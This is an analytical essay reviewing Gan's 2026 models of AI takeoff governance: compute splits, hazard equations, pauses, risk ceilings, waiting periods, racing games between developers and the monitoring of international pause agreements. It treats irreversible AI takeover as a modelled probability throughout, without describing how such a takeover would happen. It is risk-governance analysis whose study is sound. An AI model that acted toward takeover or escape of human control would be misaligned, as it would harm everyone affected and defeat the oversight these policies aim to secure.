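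The AI Futures Project also gave some numbers "for the sake of example", and Gan builds the simulation on them. At full speed, going from the Automated Coder to TED-AI takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The fourth option cuts the chance of takeover to about 40 percent. If US companies stopped, China would need about a year to catch up.

### One developer, three uses of compute

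The developer divides its compute, K, among capability research (share x), safety research (share s) and customers (the rest). Without any regulation, the shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent. In month t after the Automated Coder,

K = K₀ · 2^(t/6)

dF/dt = φ(F) · √(xK)

In the model, compute doubles every six months. F is capability, from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at TED-AI. Research speed grows with the square root of research compute, so four times the compute makes research only twice as fast. The factor φ, which represents AI's help with research, rises tenfold as F goes from 0 to 1.

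Safety knowledge, S, grows at the rate

dS/dt = 0.086 · a · y(s), where y(s) = ½ + ½·√(s/0.05)

Here a is the productivity of safety research, which Gan sets at 1 in the main scenario. When safety research gets its usual 5 percent of compute, y is 1, and a month's work removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. Giving it all the compute raises y only to 2.74, because half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half has diminishing returns.

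The hazard is the chance of catastrophe per month, given that none has happened yet:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S)

The first term, h, is the danger of operating a model of capability F, and it accumulates as long as the model is in use. The second is the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how much capability increases, not on how long the increase takes. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers by the same proportion.

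Suppose operating today's models adds 0.01 a month to the total hazard, and reaching the next level adds 0.02. A company that reaches the next level in two months adds 0.04 in all, and one that takes four months adds 0.06. Slowing down therefore increases the total hazard unless the company learns enough in the extra time to cut the 0.06 by more than a third.

At full speed, the hazard rises from 0.005 a month to 1.2 a month. If it stayed at 1.2, catastrophe would be 70 percent likely within a month. Three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. If people need six months to notice a warning sign and act on it, the sign has to appear by about month nine, when capability has covered less than a fifth of the distance to TED-AI.

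### Whether a regulator can keep two promises

Gan imagines a regulator who promises that the combined hazard will never exceed 0.0492 a month, which works out to about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. The regulator also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a rival can't overtake.

Without any safety knowledge, operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, which is 57 times the ceiling. To meet the ceiling, safety research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. If all compute goes to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so this takes at least 17.2 months. The developer has 30 months, the 18 it would have taken anyway plus the extra 12 the deadline allows.

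If safety research is half as productive as assumed, the job takes more than 34 months, which exceeds the 30-month limit, and no rule can meet both requirements. Productivity must be at least 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the assumed level. A shorter takeoff raises this minimum. With nine months at full speed instead of 18, and the other figures unchanged, the limit would be 21 months and the minimum would be 0.82.

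Even 0.57 may not be enough, since a company that spends everything on safety research never builds the final model.

### Learning first, then replaying development

Gan's main policy gets close to this minimum. The company puts all its compute into safety research for a year and leaves its frontier model unchanged. Compute quadruples in that year, so one-eighth of the new stock equals half of the old. The company can then follow its original development path at the original pace, exactly a year late, using one-eighth of its compute and leaving the other seven-eighths for safety research.

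This policy keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69. The chance of catastrophe is 8 percent at that level and 2 percent at a productivity of 1, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Nobody knows whether another policy would work if productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69.

Customers get nothing for 30 months. Gan also considers plans that are easier on them:

| Plan | Productivity it needs | Risk if productivity is 1 | Loss of service value over two years | Over five years |
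|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months of learning, then all spare compute to safety | 0.69 | 2% | 100% | 13% |
| 7.5 months of learning, then 40% to safety | 1 | 8% | 52% | 4.1% |
| 12 months of learning, then the usual 5% to safety | 1.08 | 9% | 51% | 4.7% |

The five-year losses are small because compute and quality grow so much that most of the value comes after takeoff. If takeoff took 36 months at full speed, the first plan would reduce five-year value by 43 percent instead of 13 percent.

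The ceiling alone guarantees little. A company whose hazard stayed at the ceiling of 0.0492 a month for all 30 months would run a total risk of 77 percent. The risk in these plans is low because the hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of that time.

### How much depends on judgment

Nobody has measured the 75 percent or the productivity of safety research. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Starting from a lower figure doesn't change how productive safety research must be for a plan to work, provided the regulator lowers the risk ceiling in proportion.

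The productivity figure is less reliable. Gan derives it from the AI Futures Project's guess that risk assessments could cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. To turn this into a monthly rate, Gan treats the whole scheme as a 12-month pause at the start, with no growth in compute, but the AI Futures Project proposed a cap that would mostly take effect later.

The result is sensitive to that guess. If the same pause cut the risk only to 50 percent, Gan's equations would imply that meeting the same ceiling takes at least 22 months of all-out safety research instead of 17. If it cut the risk only to 60 percent, 20 points above the original guess, they would imply 31.5 months. That is over the limit, so the promises would be impossible to keep.

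Gan concludes that measuring how much safety research reduces hazard would make such a promise practical to keep. That seems right, but it's hard to see how anyone could measure this soon, because the hazard is the chance of something that has never happened.

### If compute stops growing during a pause

Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months under every rule. This is questionable for a plan in which customers get nothing for 30 months, because a company without sales would have to persuade investors to keep paying for chips. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the LessWrong contributor wolajacy (2026) argues that a pause would probably end the investment boom and bring on an "AI winter".

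If no new chips arrive during the year of learning and growth resumes afterwards, repeating the old development path takes half the company's compute instead of an eighth. In Gan's equations, the first plan in the table would then need a productivity of 0.78 instead of 0.69, so it would still work at the assumed value of 1.

Customers would notice the difference more. In the second plan, after the learning period, capability research takes 21 percent of compute and customers get 39 percent. Without growth during the pause, capability research would need 50 percent and safety research would still need 40 percent, leaving customers with 10 percent.

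Growth in compute can also cancel much of the delay from a pause. A 12-month pause at the start delays TED-AI by only 5.2 months if the company afterwards goes back to spending half of its compute, which has grown much larger, on capability research. In Gan's model, this pause lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if safety research achieves nothing, because the company then moves through the dangerous levels faster and spends less time operating each model. If compute did not grow during the pause, the risk would rise by 0.7 points instead.

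I would not put much weight on the 4.7 points.

It depends on each advance being equally dangerous at any speed. The AI Futures Project has the opposite worry about long international agreements, that unused compute could lead to a very fast takeoff once an agreement ends.

### Early and late pauses

Pausing early leaves more time to use safety knowledge to protect later models, and the models in use during the pause are still fairly safe. If the pause comes late, smarter AI can help with the safety research, and less of what researchers learn will be out of date by the end. In August, the AI Futures Project favoured slowing down late because smarter AI could help with the research.

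Gan tests a 12-month pause in which safety research takes over the compute from capability research. The company then repeats its old path. The table shows how many percentage points the pause takes off the 75 percent risk:

| Productivity of safety research by TED-AI | Early knowledge that still works at TED-AI | Best month to start | Fall in risk, starting at once | Fall in risk, best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
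| Unchanged | all | 0 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| Tripled | all | 0 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| Unchanged | half | 2.1 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Tripled | half | 9.2 | 44.8 | 47.9 |

Waiting helps noticeably only in the last row, by three points. That gain seems too small to justify waiting, since a company that plans to pause later may miss the right time or change its mind. A much larger rise in productivity could make waiting worthwhile, but Gan doesn't test one here.

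A risk ceiling can further narrow the choice of when to start the pause. Under the assumptions of the last row, no starting date satisfies the ceiling of 0.0492. With a looser ceiling of 0.15 a month, the pause has to start between months 13.5 and 15.8. An earlier start lets too much of the knowledge fade before the final models arrive, and a later one comes after the hazard has passed the ceiling. This window is a control point in the strict sense, but it lasts little more than two months, and the regulator would need to know the hazard to find it.

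### The six rules compared

Gan splits the AI Futures Project's pause into two versions and adds a rule that takes safety compute only from customers. Each rule except that one delays some level of capability by up to 12 months. The last three columns show the fall in risk, in percentage points, and a minus sign means that the risk rises:

| Rule | What the company must do | Main scenario | Safety research half as productive | Productivity triples by TED-AI |
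|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | Reserve minimum shares for customers and safety | 59 | 35 | 63 |
| Pause with safety | Move capability compute to safety for a year | 55 | 35 | 55 |
| Safety floor | Move compute from customers to safety | 29 | 15 | 36 |
| Pause, all inference | Give customers all compute for a year | 12 | 8 | 13 |
| Risk ceiling | Slow down on reaching the ceiling, and move the freed compute to safety | 11 | −21 | 65 |
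| Older research models | Use models about 21 months old for research, in the main scenario | 7 | −6 | 19 |

The risk ceiling has the widest range of outcomes, from very good if late safety research is productive to bad if it isn't. It has no effect until about month 13, when operating the models is already dangerous, and then keeps the company at that stage for longer. The simulated company also makes no preparations, whereas one that expected the ceiling could learn first, as in Gan's main policy.

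Rules that fix shares of compute make dates predictable but leave the risk uncertain, while a risk ceiling does the opposite. The main scenario's ceiling causes a 12-month delay, which grows to 25 months if safety research is half as productive as assumed and to 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. If safety research achieved nothing, compute floors would raise the risk by 5 points and the rule on older models would raise it by 17, because both lengthen the time spent operating dangerous models.

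The safety floor reduces risk less than the best rules do, but it doesn't delay capability, so a regulator worried about rivals might still prefer it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) finds that taking compute from customers early in takeoff cuts the risk from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent for someone who starts with a lower estimate. Also cutting capability research, with the same limit on customers' losses, lowers the risk by less than one more percentage point.

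### Amodei's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that companies should slow down so that risk prevention can keep up. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed a more specific limit, under which a company that trains a significantly more capable model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. Anthropic will try a 14-day version.

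Burtsev's delay formula gives a rough idea of the effect. With a reproduction number R of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, a company's lead over its expected path takes this long to double:

| How fast research gets harder (vσ, per year) | No wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.083 | 17.7 years | 18.0 years | 18.2 years |
| 1 | 2.4 years | 2.7 years | 2.8 years |
| 10 | 12 months | 16 months | 17 months |
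| Limit as vσ grows | 10 months | 14 months | 15 months |

Once progress is fast, the wait lengthens the doubling time by a third to a half, or by more if the cycle has shortened. If a cycle took one month, a 60-day wait would triple its length. But R stays at 1.5, so the lead keeps growing.

More detailed simulations also find modest delays. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) by about two months and TED-AI by 3.5 to 5 months. The estimate generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model and finds that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. Gan doesn't simulate such short waits, but the equations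 imply that a two-month wait would delay TED-AI by about 2.6 months and a three-month wait by about 3.5 months.

These delays are longer than a single wait because the wait is repeated with each new model. They are still short because, as Gould and Bostock explain, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

A cap on compute would probably do more. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that limiting capability research to 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. In Gan's equations, the same cap delays TED-AI by 7.4 months if it starts when the Automated Coder arrives. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) favours combining a cap with a deployment lag, since the cap slows progress immediately and the lag has longer-term benefits.

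The wait may be more valuable as time for inspection. METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic assessing the company's pace. An assessment that long would fit within a 90-day wait, but not a 60-day or 14-day one.

### Objections and replies

Some critics think these measures are far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only sensible thing is to stop. Amodei considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits of AI are so large. Amodei also believes companies can build AI safely. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead allows, so it probably requires an international agreement.

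The usual objection to a slowdown in the US alone is that China would win. The AI Futures Project answers that US companies have about a year to spare, and that slowing down would also slow China, which learns from American models and methods. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, adds that the US has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Gan's model can't settle the question because it represents the rival only as a fixed deadline.

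Wolajacy also worries that AI development, once stopped, might never restart. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks this unlikely because people won't forget about such a valuable technology. Grace also argues that the harm from too much regulation is tiny compared with the harm from too little. Grace's reply addresses the fear of a permanent stop better than the fear of a long slump in investment, which could happen even if everyone wanted to restart.

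Risk ceilings have lost support even within the AI Futures Project. In August the group called risk assessment its best guess at the ideal system. In late November, *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), published on the group's blog, argued that nobody knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe, and that assessors under commercial pressure would probably approve dangerous models. If Westover is right, no one could enforce Gan's ceiling, but the rules that fix shares of compute would still be possible.

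Those rules need checking too. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what pacing means or how to implement it. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, suggests starting with regular reports on how companies use their compute, which outside auditors would verify. Even a waiting period needs such reports, because a company could otherwise run the forbidden model on chips that nobody monitors.

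Groups also disagree about when a slowdown should begin. The think tank IFP stresses the benefits that a slowdown would postpone, such as new cures for diseases, and would shift resources only after automated research passes a threshold of serious risk. In August, members of the AI Futures Project disagreed about whether to start aggressive pacing at once. In November, after METR's findings, Lifland and colleagues called it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow development. The group argues against waiting for the Automated Coder, partly because companies may already have passed more dangerous milestones by the time everyone agrees it has arrived.

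## Rival developers and the checking of agreements

Gan's simulated rules slow one developer, but a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a company that delays a release for extra testing. Competing developers will respect a control point only if they gain little by ignoring it, or if someone can catch them when they do.

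### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a simple version of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is assigned a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to all, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

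Each team cuts safety until the better chance of winning no longer makes up for the greater chance of disaster. If n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, they all settle on

s = μ / (e·n)

or on full safety if that comes to more than 1. A large μ makes the race safer because skill then decides it, and skipping precautions gains little. With μ = 1, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

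| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity make disaster more likely in every column. Disaster also becomes more likely when teams know each other's capabilities, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. The leading team then has to take just enough risk to stay ahead of the second team, and its safety level equals its capability lead divided by the level of enmity, e. At full enmity (e = 1), a lead of 0.3 means a 70 percent chance of disaster.

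These teams choose once and can't react to each other, so they can't sustain an agreement to slow down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any time while safety advances at a steady rate. Running ahead of safety risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits, so each has a selfish reason to hold back. Suppose profits grow by 1 percent a month when both firms race, and safety advances at half of full speed. The firms then do better if both keep pace with safety once the effective hazard of racing exceeds 0.5 percent a month, which is the profit growth they give up. Racing can still be an equilibrium above that level, since neither firm may want to slow down alone, but it stops being one when the hazard is high enough.

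Information has the opposite effect here. A firm that sees its rival speed up can respond, and a longer lag between building a model and releasing it delays that response, which makes a truce harder to keep. This result is probably the better guide to today's companies, which can change their plans from month to month, and it is a reason to make them disclose what their internal models can do.

### What a month's head start is worth

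*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) puts three companies into the same takeoff model as before. Each company chooses a fixed share of compute for capability research and gives 5 percent to safety. One wins a commercial prize worth half the industry's final value, and a year's head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any company wipes out all three.

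Arriving a month sooner is worth 2.75 percent of a company's expected payoff, with 0.25 percent coming from being paid earlier and 2.5 percent from better odds of winning the prize. The company will so accept up to 2.75 percent of extra cumulative hazard to save a month. But its own models carry only a third of the industry's hazard, and it ignores the harm a catastrophe would do to the other two companies. If all three reason this way, they keep speeding up until a month saved by all of them adds 8.25 percent of cumulative hazard.

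A common rule that brought everyone forward by a month would leave the odds of winning unchanged. The companies would gain only the 0.25 percent, so together they would accept only 0.25 percent of extra hazard. The difference in speed is enormous:

| Arrangement | Compute for capability research | Months to TED-AI | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing companies | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
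| Three racing companies | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Two racing companies | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three companies, speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Three companies under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The 18 months is an input to the model. Gan set the value of a head start so that three racing companies would put half their compute into capability research. If a head start were worth half as much, they would put in only 8 percent, and the risk would be 49 percent. We therefore can't use the model to predict how fast companies will race until someone measures what a head start is worth to them.

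If only one company adopts the common rule's pace, its rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls to 57 percent, and this reduction is about a quarter of what the same rule would achieve if it bound every company.

In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal safety controls and outside audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before. Even if audits raised every company's safety share to 25 percent, the risk would fall only to 54 percent because the companies would respond by racing harder. Adding a common research rule would reduce the risk to 4 percent. Such a rule would probably need government backing, since each company would gain by breaking a voluntary one and companies that set standards together may face problems under competition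 law.

### Improvements that travel between companies

Publication also slows the race in Gan's model. If every company immediately published every capability finding, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the hazard its own research adds. Racing companies would then slow to the pace of the common rule.

This result depends on the assumption that the shared frontier advances with the average of the companies' research, so that three companies that pool their findings go no faster than one. If they divided the work without duplication, they would have three times the research compute, and progress would be 1.7 times as fast under Gan's square-root rule.

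Burtsev models what happens when companies learn from each other. The reproduction number, which shows whether a small gain grows or shrinks on its next trip around the loop, becomes a table. Each entry shows how much an advance at one company adds to the next advance at another, compared with how much harder research is getting there. Here is an invented example with two companies:

| | From an advance at A | From an advance at B |
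|---|---|---|
| Next advance at A | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Next advance at B | 0.2 | 0.7 |

On its own, a lucky gain at A would shrink to 0.8 of its size on the next round, and one at B to 0.7. But each company's gain also adds to the other's. If A is 2 units ahead of its expected path and B is 1 unit ahead, then on the next round A is 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2 units ahead and B is 0.2 × 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.1 units ahead. Both gains have grown by 10 percent, and they keep growing at that rate each round. This growth factor of 1.1 is the table's dominant eigenvalue, as in the earlier example with chips and efficiency.

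When both loops are below 1, the pair crosses the threshold if the product of the two transfers exceeds the product of the two shortfalls from 1. Here the transfers give 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and the shortfalls give (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.7) = 0.06, so the pair is above the threshold. Restricting only A can be enough, because reducing its own loop from 0.8 to below 0.6 brings the pair under the threshold even if B changes nothing. If B's own loop were above 1, no restriction on A would bring the pair under the threshold.

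Reducing either transfer by more than half would also work, because a gain has to pass from one developer to the other and back to return larger. Theft usually goes one way. If B steals A's methods and A learns nothing from B, the 0.6 becomes zero and the pair's reproduction number is only 0.8. The theft still speeds up B and shortens A's lead, but it helps make the pair self-sustaining only if A can learn from what B builds, for instance because B publishes it.

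Burtsev also simulated three invented networks. An open network went from human-level AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, even with 20 percent less research effort than the reference case. A network of closed companies with the normal amount of effort took 6.1 years. Openness may therefore reduce the incentive to race but still strengthen the feedback, and neither model includes both effects. Where safety and capability findings can be separated, publishing only the safety findings would avoid much of the problem.

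### How long an agreement can hold

Countries learn from each other too. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by absorbing the leader's methods. The gains from absorption shrink as the follower gets closer. For example, a follower might gain one point a month from its own research plus a tenth of the remaining gap. When the gap is 40 points, it gains five points a month at first, and at that rate it is eight months behind. But if the leader stops, the follower needs 16 months to catch up. In Gan's main case, the follower is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up.

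Now suppose both countries pause capability research, and each watches for secret work by the other. The gap stays the same, but both keep adding chips, so a secret programme that starts later catches up sooner. Gan assumes that growing compute doesn't change the chance of finding such a programme in any one month. It leaves inspectors fewer months in which to find it. The last two columns follow from Gan's figures:

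| Months into the pause | Months a secret programme needs to catch up | Chance of finding it in time, with monitoring unchanged | Monitoring needed, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 32% | 1 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 28% | 1.2 times |
| 12 | 8.6 | 24% | 1.4 times |
| 18 | 7.1 | 20% | 1.7 times |
| 24 | 5.7 | 17% | 2.1 times |

Secret projects may also become harder to detect in practice. At Gan's rate of growth, each country has 16 times as much compute after two years, so a secret project of a given size uses a sixteenth of the share of the country's compute that it did before.

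The 32 percent comes from the payoffs. Gan gives each country 2.5 for a pause that both keep, 1 for an open race and 3.2 for a secret advance that the other side doesn't answer in time. Discovery leads to the open race. Cheating stops paying when the chance of discovery reaches (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1), or 32 percent. Monitoring costs money, and neither country will pay for more than about 1.74 times the initial amount. That limit gives the agreement's last workable date, month 18.9 in the main case:

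| Assumption changed | Last month in which the agreement works |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never starts |
| Restarting takes two months after a discovery | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | never starts |

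For comparison, the AI Futures Project's Plan A has the US and China pause for five years, from 2035 to 2040. In this model, a long pause requires either much cheaper monitoring or for the number of chips to stop growing. If research capacity stopped growing, the catch-up time would stay constant. A limit on new chips during the pause is therefore a possible control point, if inspectors can count them.

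The payoffs are not based on evidence, as Gan acknowledges, and the dates are very sensitive to them. With the catastrophe risks from Gan's simulation, where a race is 80 percent likely to end in disaster, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart in response to a breakout. Its threat to restart becomes credible only after six months of safety research, and the agreement works from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If full speed carries a 25 percent risk instead, cooperation is worth so little that the agreement fails almost immediately.

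Deterrence is also a weak standard, because a country that cheats despite a 32 percent chance of discovery in time still succeeds about two times out of three. Raising that chance to 90 percent at the start would take six times as much monitoring, far more than either country in the model would buy.

### How far behind China is

Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project. The six-month lag is fairly close to measured lags. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to December 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. Epoch AI estimates that downloadable (open-weight) models from any country have lagged by four months on average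 since January 2026.

The gap looks smaller in Stanford's AI Index, where the best American and Chinese models were only 2.7 percent apart (Caixin Global, 2026). But on benchmarks that the best models have nearly solved, a few points can represent many months of work. Such comparisons also leave out unreleased models, so the real American lead may be longer, unless Chinese companies hold back as much.

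The gap may be growing. *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026) reports that new US rules on overseas data centres and tighter blocks on distillation, the training of one model on another's output, are delaying Chinese releases. The Chinese developer Moonshot normally leaves six months between major models. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Moonshot expects this interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

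The 12-month catch-up time is much less certain, because no leader has stopped, so nobody has been able to measure it. To match that figure, Gan has to assume that 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, which found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output. The review shows that the dependence is real but doesn't measure how large it is.

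Compute estimates give a rough check on Gan's assumption about the follower's own research. In Gan's main case, that research runs at an eighth of the leader's pace, which is what a country with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would produce. Parrack estimates that the US has nine times as much AI compute as China, which puts China at 11 percent. If China used that compute equally well, its own research would run at a third of the American pace. Gan's results for followers that do more of their own research suggest that the agreement would then fail between month 2.5 and month 8.

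This also means that blocking distillation would lengthen China's catch-up time, while finding out that China never relied on it much would shorten the estimate. If policy halves the flow of methods and China's own research stays the same, the catch-up time rises from 12 months to 14.9. If the flow was only half as large all along and China's own research supplied the rest, the catch-up time is 7.6 months.

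### Which conclusions depend on the lead

A common rule works better than one company's restraint whatever China does. Burtsev's threshold doesn't depend on the lead either, because it concerns how much passes between developers. But the lead limits how slow a pace an American rule can set. At the common rule's ideal pace, the follower in Gan's model overtakes the leader after about 14 months. If the rule may delay TED-AI by at most 12 months, it lowers the three companies' risk to 47 percent, compared with 6 percent without that limit.

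A rival also changes which domestic rules reduce the danger. These are the chances of a catastrophe in either country when the follower races at full speed:

| Rule for the leader | If the danger ends when the first country reaches TED-AI | If the follower's danger continues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of compute for capability, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
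| 25% for safety, taken from customers | 57% | 99% |
| Older models for research | 87% | 97% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |

In Gan's main scenario, the risk ceiling made the leader safer when there was no rival. If there is a rival, the ceiling raises the total risk because it slows the leader at a late stage, which gives the follower time to build equally dangerous models.

The first column assumes that the winner's AI makes the loser's AI harmless, perhaps through some defensive action. Without that assumption, even a one-year American pause achieves little by itself, leaving the risk at 94 percent. If the follower also adopts half of the leader's safety findings, the risk falls to 47 percent.
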